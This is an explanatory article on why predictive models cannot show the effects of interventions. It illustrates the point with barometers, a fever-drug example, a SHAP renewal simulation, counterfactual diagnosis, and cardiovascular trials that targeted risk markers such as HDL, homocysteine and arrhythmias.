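# Predictive and causal models: why changing a prediction need not change the outcome

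## What does a predictive model tell you, and what does a causal model add?

A predictive model uses measured quantities to estimate an outcome that isn't known yet. Banks use such models to estimate which borrowers will default, and hospitals to estimate which patients will develop sepsis. A causal model describes which quantities affect which others, so people can use it to work out what would happen if they changed one of them. Statisticians often build both from the same records with the same kind of equation, which is one reason people confuse them. But even a model that forecasts defaults almost perfectly may be no help in reducing them.

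A predictive model takes in measured quantities called features, written X, such as a patient's age or a borrower's income. The outcome Y is the true state or event of interest, and the prediction Ŷ is the model's estimate of it. Analysts fit the model to past cases in which they know both X and Y, adjusting its internal numbers to bring Ŷ as close to Y as they can. They then test it on cases not used in the fitting. Both steps usually rest on the assumption, stated in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026), that all the cases are independent draws from one fixed probability distribution. If that holds, a good score on the test cases is good evidence that the model will do well on new cases from the same population.

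A predictive model estimates P(Y | X), the probability of Y given X, which is how often the outcome Y occurs among cases with features X. This probability does not depend on why the features and the outcome occur together. *Reflection on modern methods* (Arnold, Davies and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a model that predicts dangerous blood clots in the veins, which cancer patients often develop. An automatic procedure cut the model's twenty candidate features to two, the site of the tumour and the level of D-dimer in the blood. D-dimer is a protein that appears only after the blood's clotting system has switched on. It does nothing to produce a clot, but it is still useful for predicting one because it is a marker of clotting. The fitting procedure treats cause features, which help to produce Y, the same way as effect features, which Y helps to produce.

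### A barometer and a storm

The standard illustration is a barometer, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) credits to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. When atmospheric pressure drops, the mercury in the barometer falls, and a storm arrives shortly afterwards. The falling mercury predicts storms very well, but pushing it down by hand does not cause a storm. Pressure is a confounder here, meaning a common cause that makes two variables vary together although neither affects the other.

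Researchers write do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to the value x, regardless of what its usual causes would have made it. This notation distinguishes P(Y | X = x), the probability of the outcome Y among cases where X happened to be x, from P(Y | do(X = x)), the probability of Y when someone has set X to x.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that pressure drops on one day in five, that a storm follows 70% of those drops and 5% of other days, and that the barometer is always accurate. Then P(storm | low reading) is 0.70. If someone forces the reading to "low" every morning, storms still occur at their ordinary rate, so P(storm | do(low reading)) is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18. Forcing the reading to "high" also gives 0.18. The forecast of 0.70 applies only when the barometer is left to respond to the pressure.

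Not every deliberate change counts as an intervention in this sense. The same encyclopedia's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who checks the atmospheric pressure before deciding where to set the dial. The dial setting would still correlate with storms, even though a person set it. To intervene, the experimenter has to choose the setting independently of the pressure, for instance by using a randomising device. The change must also affect the outcome only through the variable in question. For example, patients who take an ineffective drug may recover faster because of the placebo effect, and a careless observer would credit the drug.

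In practice, researchers achieve independence through randomisation. A randomised trial assigns treatment by a coin flip or its equivalent, so education and health insurance, which normally influence who takes a drug, don't affect who gets it.

### Graphs, equations and potential outcomes

A causal graph shows each variable as a point, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the barometer example, arrows run from pressure to the reading and from pressure to the storm, but no arrow connects the reading and the storm. A structural causal model adds an equation that computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term, which represents everything the model leaves out.

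The encyclopedia's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example, leaving out noise for simplicity. The gas level depends on the knob, the flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if someone has pressed it, 0 if not), and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. With the knob on high, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. To represent an intervention on the flame, one replaces the flame's equation with a constant, such as "flame = 1", which removes the arrows into the flame from the graph but keeps the arrows out of it. Solving the equations again gives rare meat and a gas level still at 3. Someone who had only watched the grill in ordinary use would wrongly infer from this low flame that the knob was low.

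A second notation, common in medicine and economics, uses the potential outcome Y(a), the outcome a person would have under treatment a. With a single treatment, each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with it and Y(0) without it, and the treatment effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, a difficulty usually called the fundamental problem of causal inference (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*). But if patients are randomly assigned to treatment, the treated and untreated groups differ on average only in the treatment, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average treatment effect. Estimating the same quantity from ordinary records requires further assumptions, mainly about confounders.

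### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. The first, seeing, is about how an observation should change a belief. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The second, doing, is about the effect of an action, such as a shop doubling a price. Sales records alone can't show this effect, because customers may respond to the new price in ways that the old records don't reflect. The third, imagining, is about what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen, such as whether a person's headache would have gone away if they hadn't taken aspirin. Even a perfect experiment leaves such questions open, because nobody can go back and withhold the aspirin from the same person.

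Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, analyze one made-up drug at all three levels and get very different answers. A quarter of the population is naturally resistant to a disease. Nearly all resistant people have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors prescribe the drug to people with high blood pressure and mostly withhold it from others. The drug raises a resistant patient's chance of survival from 70% to 100%, but lowers everyone else's from 30% to zero.

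In the patients' records, 74% of those who took the drug survive, against 32% of those who did not. Resistance confounds this comparison because it leads both to the prescription and to survival, and about 74% of the treated patients are resistant, compared with 5% of the untreated. If a health official gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, whereas 40% would survive if the official withheld it from everyone. Among the patients who went without the drug and died, only about 2% would have lived if they had received it. A predictive model fitted to these records could predict the 74% and 32% survival rates with perfect accuracy, but a reader who took the gap between them for the benefit of the drug would recommend giving it to everyone, which would cause more deaths than withholding it.

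The equations in this example are known, so all three answers can be calculated, but real investigators have only data. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, complete information at one level does not determine the answers at the level above. Two variables are enough to show this. Beretta explains that for any joint pattern of X and Y, one can write a model in which X causes Y and another in which Y causes X. Both reproduce the pattern exactly, so more data of the same kind would not help an investigator choose between them.

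### Cartwright's insurance letter

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had made a closely related argument decades earlier, in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979). She began with a letter about life insurance from TIAA, a company that insures college teachers. TIAA's policyholders lived longer, on average, than the customers of ordinary commercial insurers, but the company admitted that it would be untrue to tell her she would live longer if she bought a policy. Cartwright argued that there is an objective difference between a good strategy for living longer, such as giving up smoking, and a poor one, such as buying the policy. Canal builders in Central America, for example, discovered that spraying oil on swamps checked malaria and that burying contaminated blankets did not.

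A simple proposal is that a strategy S is effective for a goal G when P(G | S) is greater than P(G). By this standard, buying the insurance policy is an effective strategy for living longer, since long life is more common among policyholders. But that correlation probably exists because of who buys the policies. Cartwright (2009) returned to the letter thirty years later in *How To Do Things With Causes* and connected the low price of the policies with the mortality of college professors.

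The proposal can also miss a real cause. Suppose smoking causes heart disease, exercise prevents it more strongly, and smokers exercise far more than other people. Smokers as a group may then have less heart disease than non-smokers. Yet smokers have more heart disease than non-smokers both among people who exercise and among people who don't. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

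Cartwright's remedy is to hold the other causes of the goal fixed and then average over them. Let K stand for each possible combination of those other causes. S is an effective strategy when

Σ P(G | S, K) P(K) > Σ P(G | K) P(K),

where each sum runs over all the combinations. Applied to the made-up drug, with K as resistance or its absence, the left side is 1 × 0.25 + 0 × 0.75 = 0.25. The right side is 0.44, the survival rate in the population as it stands. So the drug fails as a strategy for everyone, which is the right answer, even though 74% of the people who took it survived.

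The result depends on which factors go into K, as Cartwright shows with a real dispute. The graduate school at Berkeley rejected a larger share of its female applicants than of its male ones. When statisticians looked department by department, the gap largely vanished, because women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. Most readers accept that as a defence. If the gap had instead vanished when applicants were sorted by roller-skating ability, the arithmetic would be the same, but nobody would accept the defence, because applying to a crowded department causes rejection and skating well does not. Choosing the right groups therefore requires already knowing some causes, and the correlations don't supply that knowledge. Cartwright concluded that two worlds could agree in every correlation and still differ in what causes what.

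Cartwright's account has a weak spot. She requires a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every combination of background conditions, but the made-up drug helps some patients and harms others. She responds by treating such combinations as causes in their own right (swallowing acid kills, swallowing alkali kills, swallowing both may not), and grants that considerably more needs saying. Her argument about strategies still holds, since it depends only on the average being different for different choices of K. A randomised trial does separate good strategies from bad using only a correlation, but people trust that correlation because they know a coin flip decided who got the treatment, which is itself causal knowledge. Bareinboim and colleagues quote Cartwright's slogan "no causes-in, no causes-out" for this point.

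Epidemiologists must choose K whenever they fit a regression. Arnold and colleagues ask how much chemotherapy raises a cancer patient's risk of a clot. Tumour size belongs in the equation because it influences both the decision to give chemotherapy and the risk of clotting. Platelet count has to stay out because chemotherapy affects clotting partly through platelets, and holding the count fixed would hide some of the effect under study. Someone who only wanted to predict clots could use both. Even in a well-built causal equation, usually only the coefficient on chemotherapy estimates a total effect. Estimating the effect of a different change generally requires a different equation.

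### Two ways to act on a prediction

Someone who sees the barometer falling and brings in the washing is acting on a prediction. Pushing the mercury back up to prevent rain is also, in a way, acting on a prediction, but it doesn't change the weather. Discussions of predictive models often use words like "actionable" without distinguishing between these two kinds of action.

Someone who changes a model's input in order to change its prediction is intervening on a feature, and setting feature X to the value x is written do(X = x). Whether the outcome also changes depends on whether the feature causes it. A smoker who quits lowers both the predicted risk of heart disease and the actual risk, because smoking causes heart disease. A drug that only hides a symptom may lower the predicted risk without lowering the actual risk.

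The person with the washing uses the model's prediction to choose an action and leaves the inputs as they are. Most institutions use risk scores this way. Raji and colleagues stress that a score has no direct effect on anybody's outcome. For example, a school's model assigns a student a high risk score for dropping out, someone labels the student "at risk", and an adviser spends extra hours with them. If any of these steps keeps the student enrolled, it is the advising. In potential-outcomes notation, the school makes a decision D and the student's outcome is Y(D), which may be better or worse than the outcome under a different decision.

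P(Y | X) alone does not reveal whether changing X would change Y. A hospital can use a model to predict which cancer patients are likely to develop clots, then watch them more closely or give them heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. The hospital expects heparin to work because of clinical trials, as Arnold and colleagues point out, not because of the model. If heparin were useless, the model would identify the same patients just as accurately, but treating them would prevent no clots.

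## Why does suppressing a symptom change the diagnosis but not the disease?

Suppose a patient takes a medication that suppresses some symptoms of a disease. A model that diagnoses the disease from its symptoms may now give a much lower probability, but the patient is as ill as before. This is because symptoms are effects of the disease, and changing an effect doesn't change its cause. Beretta uses this example to distinguish the prediction Ŷ from the outcome Y.

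In an earlier version of the example, from *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022), a hospital uses a model to decide which visitors without a recent Covid test may come in. The model relies on symptoms, so a coughing visitor can get past it by taking cough drops, but will be just as infectious on the ward. In the paper's simulation, the hospital turns away everyone with symptoms, about 95% of whom are infected. If they all suppress their symptoms and come back, the model classifies every one of them as healthy. It is then right only about the uninfected 5%, so its accuracy for this group falls from about 95% to about 5%. When the researchers refitted the model on a mixture of cases from before and after people suppressed their symptoms, its weight on symptoms fell from about 5.1 to 3.3, because the absence of a cough had become weaker evidence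 of health.

### A fever drug and a thousand people

A made-up example with round numbers shows where the error comes from. Out of 1,000 people, 100 have a certain illness. Fever occurs in 80% of the ill and 10% of the well, so 80 ill people and 90 well people have a fever, 170 in all. The model's only feature is whether a person has a fever. Bayes' rule converts the probability of fever given illness into the probability of illness given fever:

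P(ill | fever) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47

P(ill | no fever) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.83 ≈ 0.024

Counting people gives the same answers, since 80 of the 170 people with a fever are ill, as are 20 of the 830 without one. The model works correctly for forecasting, and its predictions for all 1,000 people add up to 100, the true number of cases.

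Now a doctor gives all 170 feverish people a drug that brings their temperature back to normal and does nothing else. The model's input for each person changes to "no fever", so each prediction becomes 2.4%. The model now predicts about 4 cases among these 170 people, but 80 of them are still ill. For the whole population, the predicted total drops from 100 to 24, while the actual total stays at 100.

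The 2.4% figure came from people whose temperature was normal without a fever drug, which is good evidence of health. If a drug removes everyone's fever, temperature no longer separates the ill from the well, and the chance that a randomly chosen person is ill returns to the population rate. In symbols, P(ill | no fever) is 0.024, but P(ill | do(no fever)) is 0.10. If the doctor knows that a patient had a fever that morning, the right estimate is still 47%, because the morning's fever remains evidence of illness even after the drug has removed it.

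The same result follows from the equations of a structural causal model, where U₁ and U₂ are noise terms:

illness = U₁

fever = f(illness, U₂)

Ŷ = 0.47 if fever, 0.024 if not

The graph has an arrow from illness to fever and another from fever to Ŷ. The drug replaces the equation for fever with "fever = no", which deletes the arrow from illness to fever. The equation for Ŷ still takes fever as its input, so the predicted diagnosis changes. The equation for illness doesn't contain fever, so the drug can't change the illness.

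Beretta describes the two possibilities for any pair of variables without a confounder. If X causes Y, then P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y | X = x), and setting X has the effect the predictive model would suggest. If Y causes X, then P(Y | do(X = x)) is just P(Y). An investigator who didn't know whether fever caused the illness or the illness caused fever could therefore find out by suppressing everyone's fever and counting the ill. About 24 cases would mean that fever causes the illness, and 100 would mean that the illness causes fever.

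### Causes, effects and confounded features

A feature can also predict an outcome because of a confounder, as the barometer does. Suppose the illness comes from a contaminated well whose rusty water also stains laundry. A model could predict a higher risk of illness from a household's use of that well, from fever, or from stained laundry.

Acting on a predictor of an illness changes the actual risk only if the predictor is a cause. If nobody in a household is ill yet, switching to a clean well lowers both its predicted risk and its actual risk, because the well is a cause. A fever drug lowers only the predicted risk, because fever is an effect of the illness. Bleaching the laundry also lowers only the predicted risk, because the well causes both the stains and the illness. If X is fever or stains and Y is illness, then P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y).

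In medical imaging, *From Signals to Causes* (2026) contrasts a change in a patient's risk factors, which alters the disease and should alter the prediction, with a change of imaging device, which alters only how the image looks. A model that has learned non-causal correlations may change its prediction when a hospital replaces its scanner. The paper proposes checking whether predictions change with the risk factors but not with the device.

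Real features are often harder to classify than fever or stains, because a confounded feature can also affect the outcome. That effect may even have the opposite sign from the correlation.

### Which customers will renew?

A simulation in the documentation for SHAP shows how badly this can mislead a business. SHAP is a software tool that divides each of a model's predictions among its features, to show how much each feature raised or lowered the result. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues used their own equations to simulate 10,000 subscribers to a product, so they knew the true effect of every variable. They then trained a model to predict who would renew, giving it eight features but withholding two variables that a real company probably couldn't measure: how much each customer needs the product and how many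 bugs each customer runs into.

The three features that most affected the model's predictions, as measured by SHAP, were discount size, advertising spending and the number of bugs the customer had reported. Customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, and customers with larger discounts were less likely to. A manager who took these correlations to be causal would add bugs and cancel discounts to increase renewals.

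| Feature | Pattern in the model | True effect on renewal | Why they differ or agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None; running into bugs slightly reduces renewals | Customers who need the product report more bugs |
| Discount | Larger discount, fewer renewals | Small increase | Sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who need the product less |
| Advertising spending | More spending, more renewals | None | Spending follows usage and recent upgrades, which do raise renewals |
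| Sales calls | More calls, more renewals, but too weak | Increase | The model credits part of the effect to "interactions", which the calls produce |
| Economy | Stronger economy, more renewals | Increase | The economy is independent of the other features and the hidden variables |

The discount's estimated effect has the wrong sign because its true effect is much smaller than that of the hidden variable, the customer's need for the product. In the renewal equation, raising the discount from zero to the maximum of 50% raises a customer's chance of renewing from 50% to about 54%. One extra unit of need, which is roughly one standard deviation, raises it from 50% to about 78%. A large discount mostly indicates that the customer has little need for the product, and this lowers the predicted chance of renewal by more than the discount itself raises it.

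Advertising is a stranger case, because the model could have ignored it and used both confounders, usage and time since the last upgrade, which were among its features. But the fitting procedure favours simple models, and advertising spending summarises both confounders in a single number. A model that uses this summary can predict about as well as one that uses the real causes, so the procedure can select advertising instead. This mistake would also be harder to catch. Adding bugs is obviously a bad idea, but "more advertising brings more renewals" sounds plausible, and the company might discover the mistake only after spending the money.

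Dillon and colleagues then tried double machine learning, a method designed for causal questions. One model predicts advertising spending from the other features, and another predicts renewal from the same features. The method then tests whether the parts of spending and renewal that the models leave unexplained are correlated. It correctly found no evidence that advertising affects renewal (p = 0.85), but it wrongly gave a large negative estimate for the effect of discounts, because it can only adjust for measured confounders. To learn what discounts do, the company would have to randomise some of them or find a situation in which something close to chance decided who got one.

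SHAP accurately describes how the model's prediction Ŷ depends on a feature X, but this doesn't show whether changing X would change the outcome Y. A feature can be important because it causes the outcome, because the outcome causes it, or because it is a proxy for something unrecorded. Even when a feature is a true cause, a business may be unable to change it. The model estimated the effect of the economy well, for example, but no subscription business can control the economy.

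Even a paper with "causality" in its title may be about effects on a prediction rather than on a disease. *Quantifying Symptom Causality in Clinical Decision Making* (Romanus, Jordan and Shetty, 2025) estimates the causal effect of chest pain on a language model's diagnoses. It alters the model's internal representation of a patient's description to remove the concept of chest pain, then measures how the predicted diseases change. This is a legitimate causal effect on the prediction, Ŷ, and it can help an engineer understand the model. But it is not evidence about whether relieving a patient's chest pain would help their heart.

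### When treating a symptom does help

Whether suppressing a symptom changes the outcome depends on which outcome one means. Cholera kills mainly through loss of fluid. Replacing the fluid doesn't kill the bacteria, so if Y is infection, dehydration is an effect feature and rehydrating the patient doesn't change Y. If Y is death, dehydration is a cause feature, and rehydration saves lives. A treatment that "only treats the symptoms" of an infection may therefore still save the patient. A correlation between a marker of disease and later illness can't show whether the marker itself does harm, so researchers run trials of drugs that change the marker.

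Feedback is another exception. In eczema, inflamed skin itches, and scratching inflames it further. A treatment that stops the itch can't alter the inflammation that is already there, but it may reduce next week's. In a causal graph with time subscripts, setting today's symptom X_t doesn't change today's disease Y_t, but it can change tomorrow's disease Y_{t+1} if there is an arrow from X_t to Y_{t+1}. A graph without time subscripts can only show this feedback as a loop.

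Suppressing a response can also make matters worse. Beretta gives the example of a pole balanced upright on a moving cart. The cart moves because the pole tilts, so its movement could be called a symptom of the tilting, but it also keeps the pole up. If someone locks the cart in place, the pole falls. The argument about the fever drug holds only if fever doesn't counteract the disease in this way. More generally, replacing one equation and keeping the others is valid only if the other mechanisms stay the same, and Beretta notes that living systems often break this assumption. An immune system changes its response to a virus over time, and a virus may adapt to a vaccine. His methods for systems that change over time don't yet cover non-linear systems with feedback loops, which he calls the most significant open challenge in that line of work.

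The claim that the prediction changes also has an exception. Suppose the model's features include whether the person has taken the fever drug, and that in the old records only feverish people took it and it always worked. Among people in those records who had taken the drug and had no fever, 47% were ill, and a model fitted to the records would give that figure. A new patient with a fever could then take the drug without changing the prediction.

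This fix works only while people keep taking the drug for the same reasons. If everyone started taking it every day, with or without a fever, only 10% of those with a normal temperature and the drug in their blood would be ill, but the model would still predict 47%. A more robust approach is to give the predictor the person's earlier features along with the action and the later features, which is part of what König and colleagues propose for predicting outcomes after people have acted. With a record of the morning's fever, the estimate for that patient would no longer depend on who else takes the drug.

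Adding the drug as a feature also creates a new way to misread the model. In the records where only feverish people took it, 47% of those who took the drug were ill, compared with 2.4% of those who didn't, so the drug looks dangerous. The same thing happens with real medication. According to *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), when a risk model includes drugs for high blood pressure, their coefficient commonly has the opposite sign to their causal effect. This is probably because doctors prescribe them to people already at higher risk. The coefficient may help predict who will fall ill, but it would mislead a patient deciding whether to start treatment.

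### Diagnosis as the reverse question

A doctor usually wants to know which disease is causing the symptoms, so that treating it will make them go away. Richens, Lee and Johri (2019) turned this aim into a formal definition of diagnosis in *Counterfactual diagnosis*. They objected to the standard practice of ranking diseases by P(disease | symptoms), because a disease can be probable without causing the symptoms. Their example is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among elderly smokers, so it gets a high probability, but it is unlikely to be causing these symptoms. Angina would be a better diagnosis.

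They proposed ranking diseases by "expected disablement", the number of the patient's present symptoms that one would expect to disappear if someone cured the disease. With a single symptom S and a disease D, this is

P(S = absent | S = present, do(D = absent)),

the probability that a patient who has the symptom would not have had it without the disease. It is a question on the third of Pearl's levels, imagining, because it asks about a patient who does have the symptom. A disease that can't cause any of the symptoms scores zero, however common it is.

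In the fever example, expected disablement is lower than the probability of illness because some ill people would have a fever anyway. If, as in the researchers' disease model, a disease never prevents a symptom and different causes of a symptom act independently, other causes of fever affect the ill as often as the well. Ten of the 100 ill people would therefore have a fever even without the illness, so curing it would remove 70 of their 80 fevers. For a randomly chosen person with a fever, the probability of being ill is 80/170, or 47%, but the expected disablement is 70/170, or 41%. Suppressing all 170 fevers would not cure anyone of the illness.

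Richens and colleagues tested the idea on 1,671 written cases. One doctor wrote each case to represent a known disease, and other doctors checked it. Forty-four doctors each diagnosed at least 50 of the cases by listing a few candidate diseases, and the algorithms produced lists of the same length for the same cases. The doctors' lists included the true disease 71.40% of the time, and the standard algorithm's lists included it 72.52% of the time. Ranking diseases by expected disablement raised the algorithm's figure to 77.22%. A related measure, which counts the symptoms that would remain if the disease were their only possible cause, reached 77.26%, which placed the algorithm in the top quarter of the doctors.

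All of the algorithms used the same disease model and probabilities, so the improvement came entirely from how they ranked the diseases. It was small for the most likely disease (2.5 percentage points) and larger further down the list. The causal ranking helped most with uncommon diseases. It placed the true disease higher than the standard ranking did in 29.2% of cases where that disease was rare and 32.9% where it was very rare.

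The comparison with doctors is weaker evidence than the comparison between algorithms. The cases were not real patients. Someone who writes a case by starting from a disease and listing its symptoms makes that disease the cause, which suits a method that looks for causes. On the other hand, the doctors could read free-text notes that the algorithms didn't receive. The method also needs a causal model. Doctors and epidemiologists had supplied the links between diseases and symptoms, so the result shows the value of using existing causal knowledge, but doesn't show that an algorithm can extract that knowledge from patient records.

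More recently, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can find a cause by experiment. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, they gave seven language models simulated organisms, each with 20 genes and three observable traits. Each organism was "ill" because of a hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agents could raise or lower a gene's activity, or block the gene, and observe the effects. They had to name the fault and then propose a change that would restore the healthy traits.

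Every model was better at restoring the organism than at naming the fault. Two older Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but identified only 55% and 35% of the faults, respectively. An agent can often restore the organism by adjusting a gene further down the chain, which compensates for the fault without removing it. As with cholera, this counts as a success only if the outcome is the organism's traits rather than the fault.

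Lack of evidence explains little of the gap. In sessions where experiments could separate the true fault from a rival explanation, the agents ran at least one such experiment 91% of the time, but named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. To find out why, the researchers gave all seven models complete records of earlier experiments. The models chose correctly between two candidate faults 88% to 100% of the time when the records included the results each fault would have produced, but only 51% to 74% of the time when they had to work out those results themselves. In one session, an agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result fitted the true fault better than it fitted G008. Fourteen experiments later, the agent still named G008, then restored the organism to health.

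## What happened when trials treated a marker of risk?

Medical researchers have often tested whether changing a marker, meaning a measurement that predicts a disease, changes the disease itself. They randomly assign patients to a placebo or a drug that moves the marker in the healthy direction, then count heart attacks, strokes and deaths over the following years. Such a trial estimates the drug's effect, which may differ from the marker's because drugs usually do more than one thing in the body. If patients on the drug do no better, the marker may not be a cause of the disease, the drug may have done some separate harm, or the marker may have changed too little or too late.

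### Extra heartbeats after a heart attack

After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors commonly prescribed drugs to suppress these beats, on the theory that an extra beat can set off a fatal rhythm. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this theory. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient. If a drug removed at least 80% of a patient's extra beats, they randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo.

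*Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) gave the results for two of the drugs. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Of the 37 extra deaths, 27 were from disturbances of heart rhythm, the kind of death doctors had hoped to prevent. Both drugs slow the electrical signal through the heart muscle. The usual explanation is that in damaged muscle this can start a lethal rhythm, even while it suppresses isolated extra beats.

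CAST doesn't prove that extra beats are harmless, since they may cause some deaths while the drugs cause more. But the trial does show how badly doctors could have been misled by watching their own patients. In *Association Between Ease of Suppression of Ventricular Arrhythmia and Survival* (1995), Goldstein, Brooks and colleagues found that CAST patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress survived better than those whose extra beats were hard to suppress. A doctor with no placebo group would have seen the patients who responded to treatment outlive the others, and would probably have credited the drug. The more likely explanation is that hearts that respond easily are healthier to begin with.

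### HDL cholesterol and homocysteine

Cholesterol travels through the blood in particles called lipoproteins. People with more cholesterol in low-density lipoprotein (LDL) have more heart attacks, and people with more in high-density lipoprotein (HDL) have fewer. The drugs torcetrapib, evacetrapib and anacetrapib block CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL into other particles, so they raise HDL and lower LDL cholesterol. Statins mainly lower LDL cholesterol. Homocysteine is an amino acid that tends to be high in people who go on to have heart disease or a stroke, and B vitamins lower it.

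| Trial | Treatment | Change in marker | Patients | Effect on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILLUMINATE (2007) | Torcetrapib | HDL up 72%, LDL down 25% | 15,067 | Cardiovascular events up 25%; 93 deaths against 59 |
| ACCELERATE (2017) | Evacetrapib | HDL up 133%, LDL down 31% | 12,092 | Events in 12.9% of patients against 12.8% |
| REVEAL (2017) | Anacetrapib | HDL up 104%, all other cholesterol down 18% | 30,449 | Coronary events down 9% |
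| HOPE-2 (2006) | Folic acid, vitamins B6 and B12 | Homocysteine down 2.4 µmol/L, against a rise of 0.8 on placebo | 5,522 | Events in 18.8% of patients against 19.8%, within the range of chance |
| 26 statin trials, pooled (2010) | Statins | For each 1 mmol/L fall in LDL | About 170,000 | Major vascular events down 22%, deaths down 10% |

Torcetrapib clearly had effects besides raising HDL. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, reported that it raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mmHg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Among patients on the drug, deaths were more common in those whose potassium had fallen the most, which fits an aldosterone effect. So ILLUMINATE left open whether a drug that raised HDL without these other effects would help.

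Evacetrapib had much less effect on blood pressure and more than doubled HDL cholesterol, but *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* (Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues, 2017) found no benefit from the drug. This is much better evidence that HDL cholesterol isn't a useful target. It also casts slight doubt on LDL cholesterol as a target, because the drug lowered it by about 30 mg/dL compared with placebo, which should have prevented roughly one event in six at the rate seen in the statin trials. The lack of benefit may be partly because patients took the drug for only about two years, and statins also do less in the first year than later. Evacetrapib also reduced the number of LDL-type particles by less than it reduced the cholesterol inside them, and the number of particles may be what matters.

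REVEAL was larger and lasted about four years. *Effects of Anacetrapib in Patients with Atherosclerotic Vascular Disease* (2017) reported that non-HDL cholesterol fell by 17 mg/dL (0.44 mmol/L) in the trial. If each 1 mmol/L reduction multiplies risk by 0.78, this fall should multiply it by 0.78^0.44, or 0.90. The observed figure was 0.91. The fall in non-HDL cholesterol therefore accounts for the whole benefit, leaving none to attribute to the doubling of HDL.

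Trials of homocysteine show how hard it can be to rule out that a treatment changed a marker too little to affect the outcome. When the Homocysteine Studies Collaboration pooled observational studies in *Homocysteine and Risk of Ischemic Heart Disease and Stroke* (2002), a level about 3 µmol/L lower was associated with an 11% lower risk of heart disease. The HOPE-2 trial produced a difference of about that size. In *Homocysteine Lowering with Folic Acid and B Vitamins in Vascular Disease*, Lonn, Yusuf and colleagues (2006) estimated that the vitamins cut events by 5%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a 16% reduction to a 7% increase, so an 11% benefit was still possible. Clarke, Halsey and colleagues (2010) then pooled eight trials with 37,485 patients in *Effects of Lowering Homocysteine Levels With B Vitamins*. The vitamins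 lowered homocysteine by a quarter, but the estimated effect on major vascular events was a 1% increase, with an interval from a 3% reduction to a 5% increase. That excludes a benefit near 11%, at least over about five years.

### Why LDL cholesterol is different

The Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled the statin trials in *Efficacy and safety of more intensive lowering of LDL cholesterol* (2010). The benefit grew with the size of the LDL reduction, and trials comparing stronger with weaker statin treatment found about the same benefit per unit of reduction as trials comparing statins with placebo. But statin trials alone can't separate the effect of lowering LDL from statins' other effects, such as reducing inflammation.

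Other drugs help with that, because they lower LDL by different routes and have different side effects. In Campbell's interview *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (2026), the cardiovascular researcher Kausik Ray said that lowering LDL through five different pathways had shown cardiovascular benefits. He expected a 22% lower risk for every 38 mg/dL reduction in LDL, which is almost the 1 mmol/L used in the statin analysis. One of these pathways involves PCSK9, a protein that reduces the liver's ability to clear LDL from the blood. ACC's *VESALIUS-CV* (2025) describes a trial in which evolocumab, an antibody against PCSK9, reduced first cardiovascular events among 12,257 people with atherosclerosis or diabetes who had never had a heart attack or stroke. Inclisiran, which stops the liver from making PCSK9, also reduced major cardiovascular events, according to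 2 Minute Medicine's *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results* (2026).

It would be a strange coincidence if each of these drugs protected the heart in its own unrelated way, yet did so roughly in proportion to how far it lowered LDL. This pattern is stronger evidence that LDL causes heart attacks than any correlation between the two, and there is no similar evidence for HDL.

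### Genes as natural experiments

Researchers can sometimes learn whether a marker is a cause without giving anyone a drug. Each parent passes on one of two copies of each gene, more or less by chance. If a variant of a gene raises a marker, the people who inherit it have a higher level for a reason that has little to do with their diet, income or smoking. Comparing their disease rates with other people's is called Mendelian randomisation. The estimated effect of the marker, per unit, is

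(difference in disease risk between carriers and non-carriers) / (difference in the marker between carriers and non-carriers),

with risk usually measured as the logarithm of the odds.

The method requires that the variant affect the marker, share no common cause with the disease, and affect the disease only through the marker. Ancestry can violate the second requirement, since the frequencies of both variants and diseases differ between populations. Many genes affect several traits, which can violate the third. Researchers often combine many variants, hoping that such errors don't all bias the result in the same direction.

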